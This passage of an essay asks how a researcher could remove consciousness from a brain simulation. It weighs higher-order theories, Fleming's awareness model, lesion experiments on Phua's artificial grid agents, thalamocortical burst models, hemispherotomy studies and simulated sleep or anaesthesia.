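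She also can't check that verdict by scoring her simulation's activity. Tononi and his colleagues developed the perturbational complexity index (PCI) under the theory's influence, but Barrett and colleagues insist that it is a proxy for Φ, not an approximation. An approximation has a known limit on its error, as Newton's theory of gravity does when engineers use it to predict a rocket's path. Using PCI to estimate Φ is more like using a country's economic output to judge how well its people live, which is informative even though no formula connects the two.

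In a simulation even this loose connection disappears. The score depends only on the simulated activity, which is the same on a laptop and on a brain-like chip, although the two machines could differ greatly in Φ. Conversely, changing the global coupling in Breyton and colleagues' model makes the response to a pulse complex or simple, and so changes the score, without changing the computer's circuits. The stored values do change, and perhaps the tiny complexes in the processor change too, but nothing links the size of these changes to the score.

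Calculating Φ for the simulated network would have the same limitation, even if it were feasible. It would give the Φ of a physical network wired like the simulation, which would be worth knowing before anyone built one, but not the Φ of the computer running the simulation.

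## Removing self-monitoring

Higher-order theories tie consciousness to how a mind represents its own states. A program can arguably represent its own states on any hardware, so on these theories the memory researcher's changes to her program matter again.

A simple machine can detect red by printing "red" whenever light of a certain wavelength reaches its sensor. *What triggers explicit awareness in implicit sequence learning?* treats this kind of detection as a first-order state, which represents something in the world. According to higher-order theories, a person who consciously sees a red traffic light has both a first-order state and a second state that represents the first and amounts to "it is red that I see". With only the first state, she might still brake at the light but wouldn't experience its colour.

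Higher-order theories start from the transitivity principle, which holds that a mental state is conscious only if the person who has it is in some way aware of it. In *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness*, Rosenthal (2026), who has defended one of these theories since 1986, regards the principle as common sense and thinks a theory should explain what this awareness consists of. The principle suggests an ablation that would suit the researcher better than removing broadcast or feedback loops. She could leave the model's seeing, remembering and acting alone, and delete only the states that represent them.

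### Three accounts of what to remove

On Rosenthal's account, the second state is a thought that one is in the first state. This thought usually isn't conscious, because that would require a third state about the second. People therefore can't find these thoughts by introspection. Theorists posit them to explain why some states are conscious and others are not.

The awareness also has to seem direct. Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, give the example of someone who learns from a friend that he is jealous. He is now aware of his jealousy, but it may still not be conscious. By the same reasoning, the researcher could keep a module that inferred the model's pain from its behaviour, as long as the model had no direct awareness of the pain.

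Rosenthal thinks higher-order awareness almost certainly occurs in the prefrontal cortex. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* links his theory to one part of it, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex. A model of the hippocampus alone would lack this region. In a whole-brain model, the researcher could disconnect the region, but this would also disconnect many of the workspace neurons that Dehaene and Changeux place there. To remove only the higher-order thoughts, she would have to find the particular activity that carries them, which the theory doesn't identify.

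According to *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Rosenthal also suspects that the consciousness of mental states has no important function and is a by-product of other processes. If so, removing it should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. That would be convenient for the experiment, but the researcher couldn't then use behaviour to check whether the removal had worked.

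Two related theories would require different ablations. Peter Carruthers has held that a state is conscious if the person is disposed to have a thought about it. An idle monitor would then be enough for consciousness, so the researcher would have to disable the monitor, not just keep it inactive. Weisberg and Rosenthal object that being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it. On Uriah Kriegel's theory, awareness of a state is part of that state, so there may be no separate monitor to delete.

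The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau replaces the thought with a simpler judgement. He proposes that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex classifies activity in the sensory areas as either noise or the effect of a stimulus, and that a perception becomes conscious when its activity is classified as the effect of a stimulus. As Schwitzgebel (2026) describes the theory in *AI and Consciousness*, the perception must also affect a part of the system capable of causal reasoning, but it needn't be globally available. On Lau's theory, a model could therefore be conscious without global broadcast, but not without this judgement.

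If the researcher replaces the mechanism's output with a constant, she has to choose the constant carefully, because one that means "genuine" might let every sensory signal through, including the noise. The memory of an assault is neither noise nor a stimulus, so it is also unclear how a mechanism that separates the two should treat it.

Fleming (2020), in *Awareness as inference in a higher-order state space*, gives self-monitoring a mathematical form. In his model, the brain draws two conclusions from the same sensory signal: what is there, and whether anything is there at all. The second conclusion, which he calls the awareness state, varies only between "present" and "absent". Bayes' rule gives its probability:

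probability of "present" ∝ prior probability of "present" × the sum, over all possible contents, of (probability of that content if something is present × probability of the signal given that content)

Suppose a light is on half the time and, when on, is equally likely to be red or green. The system receives a faint signal that occurs 20% of the time when the light is red, 2% of the time when it is green, and 30% of the time when it is off. The score for "present" is ½ × (½ × 0.20 + ½ × 0.02) = 0.055, and the score for "absent" is ½ × 0.30 = 0.15. The probability that the light is on is 0.055 ÷ 0.205, or about 27%, so the system reports seeing nothing. But if an experimenter makes it guess the colour, it favours red over green by ten to one. Fleming's simulations show the same pattern, with confidence about which stimulus appeared varying even on trials that the model would class as unseen.

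To remove awareness on this account, the researcher would delete the awareness state and keep the states that represent contents. Fleming suggests that the awareness state may lie in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. Fixing this state at "absent" wouldn't be enough, because people who report seeing nothing are still aware of seeing nothing. Fleming cites an experiment in which monkeys reported whether a faint shape had appeared. Some of their prefrontal neurons tracked the decision "seen" and others tracked "unseen", with similar strength. Judging that nothing is there therefore seems to be an active state, and a model stuck in it might resemble someone staring at a blank screen more than someone unconscious.

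Fleming also thinks brains may need a long period of development to learn this distinction between presence and absence. A model trained from scratch might never learn it, but an emulation copied from an adult would already have it. His main claims are about reports of awareness. He separates them from a stronger reading, on which experience itself depends on the same mechanism. The researcher could use only the stronger reading to judge whether her model feels anything.

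All three accounts leave the modeler with a practical difficulty, because a brain monitors itself in many ways that don't seem to produce experience. Schwitzgebel's examples are a speaker keeping track of what her listener knows about her aims, and someone correcting a movement already under way. In some sense, even a computer that reads its own memory represents its own processing. A higher-order theorist can say that these are the wrong kind of representation, but then has to explain what the right kind is. *Meta-representations as representations of processes* notes that this is a challenge for anyone trying to build such representations into an AI system. It is equally a challenge for anyone trying to remove them from a model.

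### A higher-order state with nothing beneath it

The researcher might do the opposite and delete the model's pain circuits while leaving the monitor in place. Rosenthal's theory implies that this system could experience pain, even though it seems obvious that a system with no pain circuits can't be in pain.

On Rosenthal's view, what an experience is like depends on how the higher-order state represents the first-order one, and that representation can be wrong. In change blindness, for example, someone fails to notice that an object has changed and is still aware of seeing it as it was, although there is evidence that her visual system has registered the new version. Rosenthal argues that being aware of a state that doesn't exist is a special case of this kind of error. *Is Higher-Order Misrepresentation Empirically Plausible?* explains that theorists who accept misrepresentation think the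 higher-order state is sufficient for the experience, whether or not the state it represents exists. On this view, if the monitor represented the model as being in pain, the model would experience pain.

The philosopher Ned Block thinks that these empty higher-order states refute any higher-order theory that claims to explain experience itself. *phenomenally hot*, a blog post about a seminar that Block co-taught, reports his argument that an empty higher-order thought would produce a conscious state that no higher-order thought is about. But the theory says that a state is conscious only if a higher-order thought is about it.

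Jonah Wilberg has tried to defend the theory by arguing that consciousness is a property of mental states, so if the state doesn't exist, nothing is conscious. Berger rejects this solution in *Consciousness is Not a Property of States*. Deleting the model's pain circuits would prevent it from consciously experiencing pain if Wilberg is right, but if Berger is right, it could still do so without having a pain state.

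Rosenthal points out that his theory doesn't predict that empty higher-order states ever occur, and that a theorist could stipulate that they never do. This may be a fair reply about ordinary brains, where pains presumably trigger the thoughts about them. It doesn't help if a researcher has deleted a model's pain circuits, because the monitor would still receive signals from the rest of the model, and those might trigger the thought "I am in pain".

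Lau's and Fleming's accounts seem less vulnerable to this problem. Lau's mechanism evaluates activity in the sensory areas, so without that activity it would have nothing to evaluate. Fleming thinks first-order states clearly contribute to experience. But since the researcher doesn't know which account is right, she should remove the monitor whatever else she removes.

### Blindsight and the prefrontal cortex

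Higher-order theorists often cite blindsight, in which patients with damage to V1 respond to objects they deny seeing. Rosenthal argues that his theory explains this easily, because it separates perception from awareness of perception. However, the damage is at the back of the brain, far from where he locates that awareness. Lamme explains the same cases by the loss of feedback to V1, and a workspace theorist could say that the remaining signal is too weak to cause ignition. Blindsight is therefore only weak evidence that these patients lack a monitor.

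The evidence about the prefrontal cortex is more direct. Rosenthal cites a 2006 study by Lau and Richard Passingham that found that conscious and unconscious perception differed specifically in this region. According to Schwitzgebel, Lau also argues that invisible stimuli activate the visual cortex as much as visible ones do, once experimenters control for how well people perform the task. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* calls both the consistency and the interpretation of the prefrontal findings controversial. Even a perfectly consistent correlation would not show that the region is necessary for experience. To show that, researchers would need to know what happens when it is damaged or silenced.

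Fleming predicts that inactivating the awareness state could change what people say they see without changing how well they discriminate, a type of blindsight. But he adds that negative results would not be surprising, because the prefrontal and parietal network is flexible and other parts of it might compensate for a single lesion. This is plausible, and the surviving neurons in Achilli and colleagues' simulated workspace did compensate for small lesions. The possibility of compensation also makes the theory hard to test, because a patient who remained aware after the damage would not be evidence against it.

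After prefrontal damage, a patient might say that she sees less than before, even though she can tell objects apart as well as ever. She may experience less, or she may experience just as much but have lost confidence in her perception or have trouble reporting it. Fleming describes a similar debate about healthy people, in which some researchers think that frontal and parietal activity reflects reporting or better performance rather than awareness.

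Measuring confidence doesn't resolve the dispute. In *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence*, people judged the orientation of faint patterns, and they sometimes seemed to know they had answered correctly without knowing they had seen anything. Damage could therefore affect confidence and visibility separately. Asking patients how visible something was is better than asking how confident they are, but a patient who has trouble reporting her experience might give the same answers as one whose experience has faded. The researcher would have the same problem interpreting her model if it reported less after she removed the monitor.

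### Phua's artificial agents

In software, a researcher can remove a monitor exactly and leave everything else as it was. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, did this with small artificial agents that move around a grid and can see an area of seven by seven squares. The main experiments used four designs:

- a feedforward agent with no memory
- a recurrent agent, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next
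- a workspace agent, which also has four memory slots whose combined contents reach the part that chooses actions
- a self-model agent, which adds to the workspace agent a module that receives no direct input from the grid, only the workspace's contents, the recurrent state and information about the action that the agent is about to take

The agents learned by imitating a program that could already solve the tasks, but they were tested without it. They trained on 4,000 episodes of up to 32 steps each, or 8,000 for the third experiment. For the main comparisons, Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points and kept only those that matched the program on more than 95% of steps.

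In the first experiment, the self-model agent saw a noisy cue and had to move to one of two zones to show which kind it was. On half the trials, it also gave a confidence level between 0 and 1. A level above 0.5 counted as a bet, which won a point if the answer was right and lost one if it was wrong. A lower level counted as declining to bet. Part of the training taught the agent to predict whether its own intended answer was correct.

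Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros. The agents still chose the right zone 88.2% of the time, compared with 88.5% before, but their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. Before the lesion, confidence was higher on a randomly chosen correct trial than on a randomly chosen incorrect one 92% of the time. After the lesion, this figure was 50% in every copy, which is chance, because confidence stayed at about 0.54 whatever happened.

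Phua compares this result to blindsight, but the agents' design made it almost inevitable. The confidence output received input only from the self-model, while in this experiment the part that chose actions bypassed the self-model entirely. Setting the self-model to zero was therefore bound to make confidence uninformative and leave the actions unchanged. The design did not guarantee that the intact self-model would learn to predict errors so well, which it did by reducing 89 input values to roughly two independent quantities.

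Rosenthal would probably deny that this lesion removed higher-order awareness, because he considers it "plainly different from metacognition", the ability to monitor and assess what one knows. People can be aware of a thought without being able to assess it, and they can monitor thoughts they are unaware of, as when the solution to a problem comes to mind long after they stopped thinking about it. Phua's self-model fits Lau's or Fleming's account somewhat better, but it predicts whether an answer will be right rather than whether something has been seen.

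Phua also left the self-model on while reducing the workspace to zero slots, which removed much of what the self-model monitors. The self-model's confidence became uninformative, with a score of 49%, rather than too high. The agents declined 13.6% of bets, up from 4.4%. The self-model still received the recurrent state and the intended action, so this was not quite the empty higher-order state that worries Rosenthal's critics. The result also concerns the monitor's accuracy, and on Rosenthal's theory an inaccurate monitor can still produce an experience.

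The second experiment tested the workspace itself. The workspace agent saw two cues and later had to report both. With four workspace slots, the 20 copies reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes. With two slots they did so in 28.1%, and with none they never did. Judging by these percentages, the drop from four slots to two was large, though the paper gives two different figures for its standardised size, 9.70 and 1.65. The design guaranteed complete failure with no slots, because information about the cues could reach the agent only through the workspace.

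A smaller test, with five copies, examined the agents' internal states while they could not report. A decoder could identify the stimulus about equally well with one, two, three or four slots, but not with zero. So although halving the workspace greatly reduced performance, it did not erase the trace of the stimulus. If the memory researcher removes only part of a workspace and her model fails a task, the information may still be there.

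In the third experiment, Phua added random noise to the workspace slots. Noise at only 4% of the signal's strength lowered the workspace agent's accuracy from 100% to 75%. The self-model agent stayed above 80% even when the noise was half as strong as the signal. Phua concludes that a workspace broadcasts noise along with information, and that self-monitoring provides quality control. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. Phua acknowledges that the self-model agent was also robust when the self-model was turned off and the actions depended directly on the workspace, so the robustness may have come from some other part of the agent's design or training.

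Phua also adapted the perturbational complexity index to these agents by injecting a pulse of noise and measuring how well the activity that followed could be compressed. Adding a workspace that ties the system together lowered the score, though it should have raised it if complexity indicates integration. The feedforward agent scored 0.84, the recurrent agent 0.78 and the workspace agent 0.33. Phua suggests that activity driven by a shared broadcast is repetitive and so compresses well, while the simpler agents may score highly because their activity is disorganised when they fail.

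Another possible reason is that the scores aren't comparable, since the paper describes the pulse and the recording as taking place in the workspace, which the two simpler agents don't have. Phua presents the result as a warning about using such measures on artificial systems, not as evidence against the index in people. The result means that removing a workspace could raise the score of the memory researcher's model, so she can't use a falling score to confirm that a removal has worked.

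Finally, Phua tried to use the markers to predict how much worse the agents would do under unfamiliar conditions. A measure of broadcast explained about 15% of the variation. A complexity measure (the difference between an agent's scores on correct and incorrect trials) explained another 2%, and the accuracy of the agent's confidence explained a further 19%. Agents with higher marker scores tended to cope worse with new conditions. The confidence measure mostly just distinguished the agents that had a working self-model from those that didn't.

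Phua states that the agents "are not conscious" and limits the paper's claims to access consciousness. Phua assumes, rather than finds, that the agents feel nothing. Phua argues that because the agents pass the theories' tests without feeling anything, such tests could lead people to see consciousness where there is none. But someone who thought a self-model was enough for experience could conclude from the same results that the intact agents were conscious. The experiments show how confidence, memory and resistance to noise depend on each part of these agents. They can't show that a lesion ended an experience, because every measurement would have been the same whether or not the intact agents had experiences.

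### Whether unmonitored pain would hurt

Removing self-monitoring protects the simulation only if unmonitored pain is not felt. A critic can object that pain is bad because of how it feels, whether or not the sufferer represents herself as being in pain.

Weisberg and Rosenthal reply by imagining someone who says, "I am in pain, but wholly unaware of myself as being in pain." They think nobody would call this pain conscious. They also appeal to Nagel's idea that a conscious state is like something *for* the organism that has it. They argue that a state couldn't be like anything for an organism that was in no way aware of it.

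Daniel Stoljar instead takes Nagel's phrase to mean that a state is conscious if being in it makes the subject feel some way, which doesn't obviously require any awareness of the state. Weisberg and Rosenthal answer that unconscious anxiety can change someone's mood and behaviour even though there is nothing it is like to be in that state. They conclude that Stoljar has to add that the subject is aware of how she feels, which brings back the transitivity principle. A critic could respond that the person does feel the anxiety but hasn't recognised it as anxiety.

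The imagined sentence about pain is also weaker evidence than it seems. A person could say it sincerely only if she noticed the pain she claims to be unaware of, so it would sound absurd even if unnoticed pains did hurt. It sounds less absurd to say that a snail is in pain but doesn't represent itself as in pain. Schwitzgebel describes a related problem with the evidence from people. If introspecting or remembering an experience requires a higher-order representation, every experience that people report will have had one, even if many unreported experiences did not.

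Critics have long objected that higher-order theories would deny experience to many animals, perhaps all. Defenders can reply that animals have higher-order states too. A reviewer of *The Consciousness Paradox*, Rocco Gennaro's book on higher-order thoughts, agrees with Gennaro that some version of the theory could be true and still allow animals and infants to be conscious. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes it harder to build a simulation without the necessary states. If those states are simple enough for a mouse or a baby, a detailed brain model may contain many of them, and they may not all be in the prefrontal cortex.

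Block thinks that higher-order theories might explain awareness of one's own sensations, but that a sensation can be felt without this awareness. *Higher-order theories of consciousness and what-it-is-like-ness* also argues that these theories fail to explain what experience is like. If Block is right, removing the monitor would remove only the model's awareness of its pain, not the pain itself. The model might still react to damage, much as Phua's agents still found the right zone, but it could no longer represent or report its own suffering, so to the researcher it would look the same as a model that felt nothing.

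## Disconnecting the thalamus and simulating sleep or anaesthesia

Instead of removing self-monitoring, the memory researcher could copy the conditions under which people seem to stop experiencing anything, such as dreamless sleep and most kinds of general anaesthesia. Many neuroscientists link these states to changes in signalling between the cortex and the thalamus. She could disconnect the thalamus from the cortex in her model, or keep all the connections and change how the simulated neurons behave.

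### How the thalamus couples the two ends of a cell

Most signals from the eyes, ears and skin pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, and the cortex sends signals back, forming loops. These loops involve two types of thalamic cell. Relay cells, or core cells, connect to precise targets in the middle and deep layers of the cortex, so one relay cell might carry signals from a single whisker. Matrix cells spread their connections over a wide area, and many of these end in layer 1, at the surface. They can change how strongly a whole patch of cortex responds.

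The neuroscientists Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum have proposed that awareness depends on how matrix cells affect the large pyramidal cells of layer 5. Each pyramidal cell has short branches near its body, where input from the senses mostly arrives, and a long branch that reaches up to the surface of the cortex, where the matrix fibres end. If input arrives only at the bottom, the cell fires single spikes. If it arrives at both ends at almost the same time, the cell can fire a rapid burst, but only if the two ends can influence each other. This coupling depends on the thalamus exciting a zone partway along the long branch. On this proposal, the researcher could remove awareness from her model by blocking the coupling, while keeping every neuron.

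Many existing simulations could not meet the condition. CerebroSim uses point neurons, which have no separate ends to couple, and the Allen Institute's model of the mouse cortex leaves out the thalamus, which would couple the ends.

Much of the evidence comes from mice. *A burst-dependent thalamocortical substrate for perceptual awareness* (Whyte, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which Takahashi and colleagues trained mice to report faint movements of a whisker. Bursting in layer-5 cells distinguished trials on which the mice reported a movement, rightly or wrongly, from trials on which they didn't. When the experimenters excited the tops of these cells with light, the mice reported more movements, including some that hadn't happened. When they used drugs to inhibit either the tops of the cells or POm, a part of the thalamus rich in matrix cells, movements had to be stronger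 for the mice to report them.

The false alarms are consistent with the idea that bursts correlate with what a mouse perceives, not just with what happened to its whisker. But the false alarms would also occur if bursts made the mice more likely to respond regardless of what they felt.

### The 2025 burst model

Whyte's team, which included Aru and Larkum, built a model to test whether this circuit could also explain a more complicated kind of perception. It has 90 layer-5 cells arranged in a ring, each paired with an inhibitory neuron. Each group of nine layer-5 cells shares one matrix cell, which receives signals from all nine and sends signals back to their tops. Neighbouring layer-5 cells excite each other, while inhibition spreads further around the ring.

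A stimulus can set off the following sequence:

1. Input to the lower ends of some layer-5 cells makes them fire single spikes.
2. These spikes excite a matrix cell, which excites the tops of the same cells and makes it more likely that signals will pass between their two ends.
3. A spike that travels up to an excited top can start a plateau, a long-lasting rise in voltage.
4. If the plateau's effect reaches the cell body, the cell switches from single spikes to bursts, which excite the matrix cell further.

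To imitate the whisker task, the team gave part of the ring a 200-millisecond pulse of current. They counted the pulse as detected if the number of spikes in the following second exceeded a threshold chosen to minimise misses and false alarms. "Awareness" in this task therefore means only that somebody reading the spikes could tell that there had been a stimulus, not that anything in the model noticed it.

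When the modellers inhibited the simulated thalamus, the model needed a stronger pulse to reach the same rate of detection, just as the mice had. Inhibiting the tops of the layer-5 cells raised the threshold by a similar amount, but it did so by moving the tops further from the point at which a plateau can start. Thalamic inhibition hardly changed that distance, but it made signals less likely to pass between the two ends of each cell. In both cases fewer cells burst, and the total number of spikes fell.

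The team then used the same circuit, with the same parameters, to simulate the rivalry that occurs when each eye sees a different picture. They stimulated opposite sides of the ring. Whichever side first formed a loop with the thalamus began to burst and suppressed the other side. As its cells fatigued, the other side escaped from inhibition, first with single spikes and then with bursts. With equal inputs, each side dominated for about three seconds at a time. When the team weakened one input, the side with the stronger input dominated for about 6.5 seconds at a time and the other for about two. Strengthening both inputs made the sides alternate faster. People show the same patterns in rivalry experiments.

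Inhibiting the thalamus on one side shortened that side's turns, and inhibiting it on both sides made the alternation faster. So less thalamic drive made simulated percepts harder to start and quicker to end, but it did not abolish them. A complete cut should stop bursting altogether. In the model's equations, only thalamic spikes maintain the coupling between a cell's ends. Without them, the coupling decays to a twentieth of its value in about 2.4 seconds, and a plateau could then no longer affect the cell body.

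Rivalry doesn't require this mechanism. Earlier models produced rivalry with single-point neurons in the cortex and no thalamus, and Whyte and colleagues accept that a model of average firing rates could reproduce the large-scale behaviour of theirs. They need the bursts to explain what drugs and light do to particular cells. They also suggest that in the detection task a burst is only a way for a stimulus to start activity that reverberates around the loops and stands out from the background. A modeller who removed the bursts could restore awareness by strengthening some other connection if awareness depends on the reverberating activity, but not if it depends on the coupling inside the cells.

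They think their circuit fits four theories of consciousness. The wide reach of matrix cells might help produce the ignition described by workspace theory, and the thalamic loop could extend recurrent processing theory, which has focused on loops within the cortex. Bursts make a signal easier to tell from noise, which fits higher-order theories based on that judgement. The team also found in an earlier model that matrix-type control of bursting maximised an approximate measure of integrated information.

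A circuit that fits all four theories can't help anyone choose between them, and none of them implies that the thalamus is indispensable. Lamme's loops within the visual cortex, for instance, might continue without it. The model also leaves out relay cells, so it cannot show what would happen if the researcher removed them. It has only one level of cortex and cannot represent any contribution from prefrontal areas.

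### Isolated hemispheres

Surgeons disconnect a much larger area of human cortex when they perform a hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy. They sever the diseased cortex from the thalamus, the brainstem, the basal ganglia and the opposite hemisphere, but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient wakes up and talks, using the other hemisphere. The isolated cortex can't produce speech or movement, and it receives no sensory input except smell in some patients. The philosopher Tim Bayne and the neuroscientists Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini have asked whether such tissue could be an "island of awareness", with experiences such as dreams that no behaviour can reveal.

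All three took part in a study of ten children by Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*. The study compared scalp recordings made while the children were awake, before the operation and between seven months and almost three years afterwards. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of the children and a large region at the back and side of one hemisphere in the other three. The main measure was the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply the strength of brain waves falls as their frequency rises. It becomes more negative when slow waves dominate, as they do in deep sleep and under deep anaesthesia.

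After surgery, the exponent of the isolated cortex became more negative in all ten children. The team compared the values with those of 44 healthy children who took a daytime nap. Values in the connected hemispheres were closest to wakefulness, while those in the isolated cortex fell between the two deeper stages of non-dreaming sleep. In nine of the ten patients, the isolated cortex's value was outside the range of the awake healthy children. The diseased cortex was already slightly slow before the operation, but the change afterwards was much larger.

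Unlike a cortex in ordinary sleep, the isolated cortex produced no spindles, the short bursts of faster waves that the thalamus generates during sleep. Its slow waves were also smaller and longer than those of the sleeping children. Both differences would be expected without a thalamus to synchronise the cortex.

Hemispherotomy cuts several connections at once, so it does not isolate the effect of losing the thalamus. The other hemisphere also lost its links across the brain, but it kept its connections to the thalamus and brainstem, and its activity did not slow significantly. The loss of input from below the cortex therefore probably caused the slow waves. Whether the thalamus or the brainstem mattered more remains unclear, because injuries to the brainstem's arousal systems and drugs that inactivate the thalamus can each produce slow waves.

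Brain scans seem to support a different conclusion. *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere* (Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues, 2026) reports scans of 26 people after the operation and 24 healthy people. The default-mode network is a group of regions whose activity rises when people remember, daydream or think about the future. The researchers chose a point in this network and looked for other places where activity rose and fell with it. They could do this in only eight isolated hemispheres, because in the others the damage overlapped too much with the network.

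In those eight, activity at the back of the network still rose and fell with activity at the front, as it did in healthy people. In healthy brains, some regions outside the network become less active as the network becomes more active, and this opposition was weaker in the isolated hemispheres. Two patients had also been scanned before surgery, and in both the operation seemed to have split one network into two separate halves. In one of them, though, the link to the front of the isolated half was missing five months after the operation. The sample is small, and Bauer and colleagues could not rule out that some of the signal near the midline had leaked from the healthy side during image processing.

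The two results are compatible because they reflect activity on different timescales. The scans track blood oxygen, and the analysis kept only fluctuations lasting about 12 to 110 seconds. The spectral exponent came from electrical waves lasting two seconds or less. Neurons could fall silent together every second or so while the average activity of distant regions still rose and fell together over half a minute. The isolated hemisphere keeps its internal wiring, which may be enough to coordinate the slower changes.

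Signals from blood vessels can also look like connections between brain regions. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization*, scanned two boys after the operation. In one of them, the isolated cortex appeared to communicate with the cerebellum, although the surgeons had cut every route between them. The apparent connection vanished when the team removed the signal from a large vein. The networks inside the isolated hemispheres remained after this correction, so the vein's signal cannot explain all of them. They also persisted with low blood flow, which in the older boy's isolated hemisphere averaged little more than a third of the healthy level.

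The same team used a computer program to compare the older boy's hemispheres with the brains of people with severe brain damage. They had trained it to distinguish patients in a minimally conscious state, who sometimes follow a command or track an object, from patients in a vegetative state, who show only reflexes. It gave the isolated hemisphere a 65% probability of belonging to the minimally conscious group, compared with 96% for the connected one. The boy attended an ordinary high school and spoke three languages, which shows that the program's categories fit these patients poorly. The team treats the result as only indicative.

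Bauer and colleagues regard activity in the default mode network as necessary for consciousness but not sufficient. They cite studies in which the network breaks down under propofol and ketamine and in patients with disorders of consciousness. If they are right, finding this activity in an isolated hemisphere removes one reason to rule out consciousness but does not show that the hemisphere is conscious. Colombo and colleagues cite other studies in which the network survives coma, anaesthesia and deep sleep, and one in which psychedelic drugs disrupted it during vivid experiences. These studies suggest that the network's activity isn't necessary for consciousness either, and that its survival in an isolated hemisphere is very weak evidence of consciousness there.

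The slow waves are better evidence, because they reflect moments when cortical neurons stop firing, which interrupts the complex exchanges that many theorists consider essential to consciousness. But they don't prove that consciousness is absent. In a large survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, people reported no experience after about 70% of awakenings from the deepest stage of sleep, but did report one after the rest. People with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, have strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Colombo and colleagues conclude only that awareness in the isolated cortex is probably absent or reduced. Both teams suggest measuring PCI there next, but the PCI threshold is based on people who could later describe what they had experienced, which an isolated hemisphere cannot do.

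The memory researcher can't assume that her simulated cortex would produce slow waves if she disconnected its thalamus. Colombo and colleagues think real cortex does so because slow waves are its default activity when subcortical input stops, but a simulated cortex's default activity depends on its parameters.

### Changing the state and keeping the wiring

The model in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity* (Sacha, Tesler and colleagues, 2025) shows how much depends on those parameters. It links 68 cortical regions according to human brain scans and has no thalamus, yet its activity resembles wakefulness at its standard settings.

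The team imitated sleep by increasing adaptation, the tendency of a neuron to become harder to excite each time it fires. Acetylcholine, one of the brain's chemical signals, keeps adaptation low during wakefulness, and its level drops in non-dreaming sleep. They imitated propofol by making inhibitory signals last longer, and ketamine and xenon by making excitatory signals shorter. They also increased adaptation slightly in both anaesthetic settings.

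By studying a single patch of cortex with 10,000 neurons, they worked out why these changes all produce slow waves. With weak adaptation, the patch has two stable states, silence and continuous firing, so a brief stimulus can start activity that continues by itself. Above a critical strength of adaptation, only silence is stable. Adaptation builds up while the neurons fire and fades while they are silent, so a patch near the critical strength alternates between firing and silence. Longer inhibition or shorter excitation lowers the critical strength, so a smaller increase in adaptation is enough to start the cycle.

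The team then simulated a pulse to one region at the front of the brain and calculated the PCI. In the wake-like state, the pulse spread widely, and some regions responded late. In the other states, it reached only a few regions, mostly soon after the pulse. Across 60 runs of each condition, wake-like scores were significantly higher than scores in any other state. The two anaesthetic settings did not differ reliably, and both scored lower than sleep. The runs differed only in their random noise, so they show how this model behaves but not how much real brains vary. The researcher also cannot infer the Φ of her computer from these results.

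The researcher should be cautious about choosing the simulated ketamine settings for their low PCI, because she might be copying a state in which people dream. Breyton and colleagues' volunteers had high PCI scores under ketamine and later described dreamlike experiences, but in Sacha and colleagues' model ketamine scores as low as propofol. Sacha and colleagues compared the model's scores with human results for xenon, propofol and midazolam, but not ketamine. They also calculated how closely activity follows the brain's wiring. In people this correspondence increases in deep sleep and under propofol but not under ketamine, and the model reproduced all three results. So for simulated ketamine, the low PCI suggests unconsciousness but the correspondence with wiring doesn't.

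Luppi, Mediano and colleagues (2022), in *Whole-brain modelling identifies distinct but convergent paths to unconsciousness*, changed a single parameter that scales the strength of inhibition. They used a map of the receptors that propofol acts on to set how strongly each of 68 regions responded to the change. They then compared how the correlations between regions shifted over time in the model and in scans of 16 people. The model best matched the awake scans at a setting of 0.02 and the anaesthetised scans at 0.52. It matched the anaesthetised scans less well when the team shuffled the receptor map or gave every region the same value.

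The same parameter also helped the model match scans of 21 patients with disorders of consciousness caused by brain injury, although the receptor map made no difference for them. Greater inhibition can't fully explain such disorders, since a few people with them wake up when they take zolpidem, a drug that enhances inhibition.

| State imitated | Parameter | Wake-like value | Changed value | Model |
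|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep sleep | adaptation | 5 picoamperes | 120 picoamperes | Sacha and colleagues |
| Propofol | duration of inhibition | 5 milliseconds | 7 milliseconds | Sacha and colleagues |
| | adaptation | 5 picoamperes | 30 picoamperes | |
| Ketamine or xenon | duration of excitation | 5 milliseconds | 3.75 milliseconds | Sacha and colleagues |
| | adaptation | 5 picoamperes | 30 picoamperes | |
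| Propofol | scaling of inhibition | 0.02 | 0.52 | Luppi and colleagues |
| Brain injury | scaling of inhibition | 0.02 | 0.40 | Luppi and colleagues |

Luppi's team also tried leaving the inhibition unchanged and replacing the healthy wiring between regions with the average wiring of the injured patients. This made the model match patients better than healthy people, reversing the earlier result. It also matched people under propofol better than people who were awake, although none of the people under propofol had a brain injury. Randomly rewiring the model had the same effects, but rewiring it into a regular lattice did not.

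These comparisons show which group the model resembles more, but not that it resembles either closely, because changing the wiring can worsen the match to both groups. They also show that changing a setting and changing the wiring can push a model towards similar activity.

### Unable to be conscious, or only asleep?

A person in dreamless sleep is not experiencing anything but can wake up, while a person with severe brain damage may never wake. Similarly, a model put into a sleep-like state by changing a parameter keeps the structure it uses in its wake-like state, so at most it lacks consciousness while in that state, not the capacity for it.

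Sanz Perl, Pallavicini and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbations in dynamical models of whole-brain activity*, argue that no single score could capture this difference. They compare a state of consciousness to a mechanical system at rest, where knowing the system's position isn't enough to predict whether a light push would move it. A complete description of a brain state would therefore include both how closely it resembles wakefulness and how it would respond to a disturbance.

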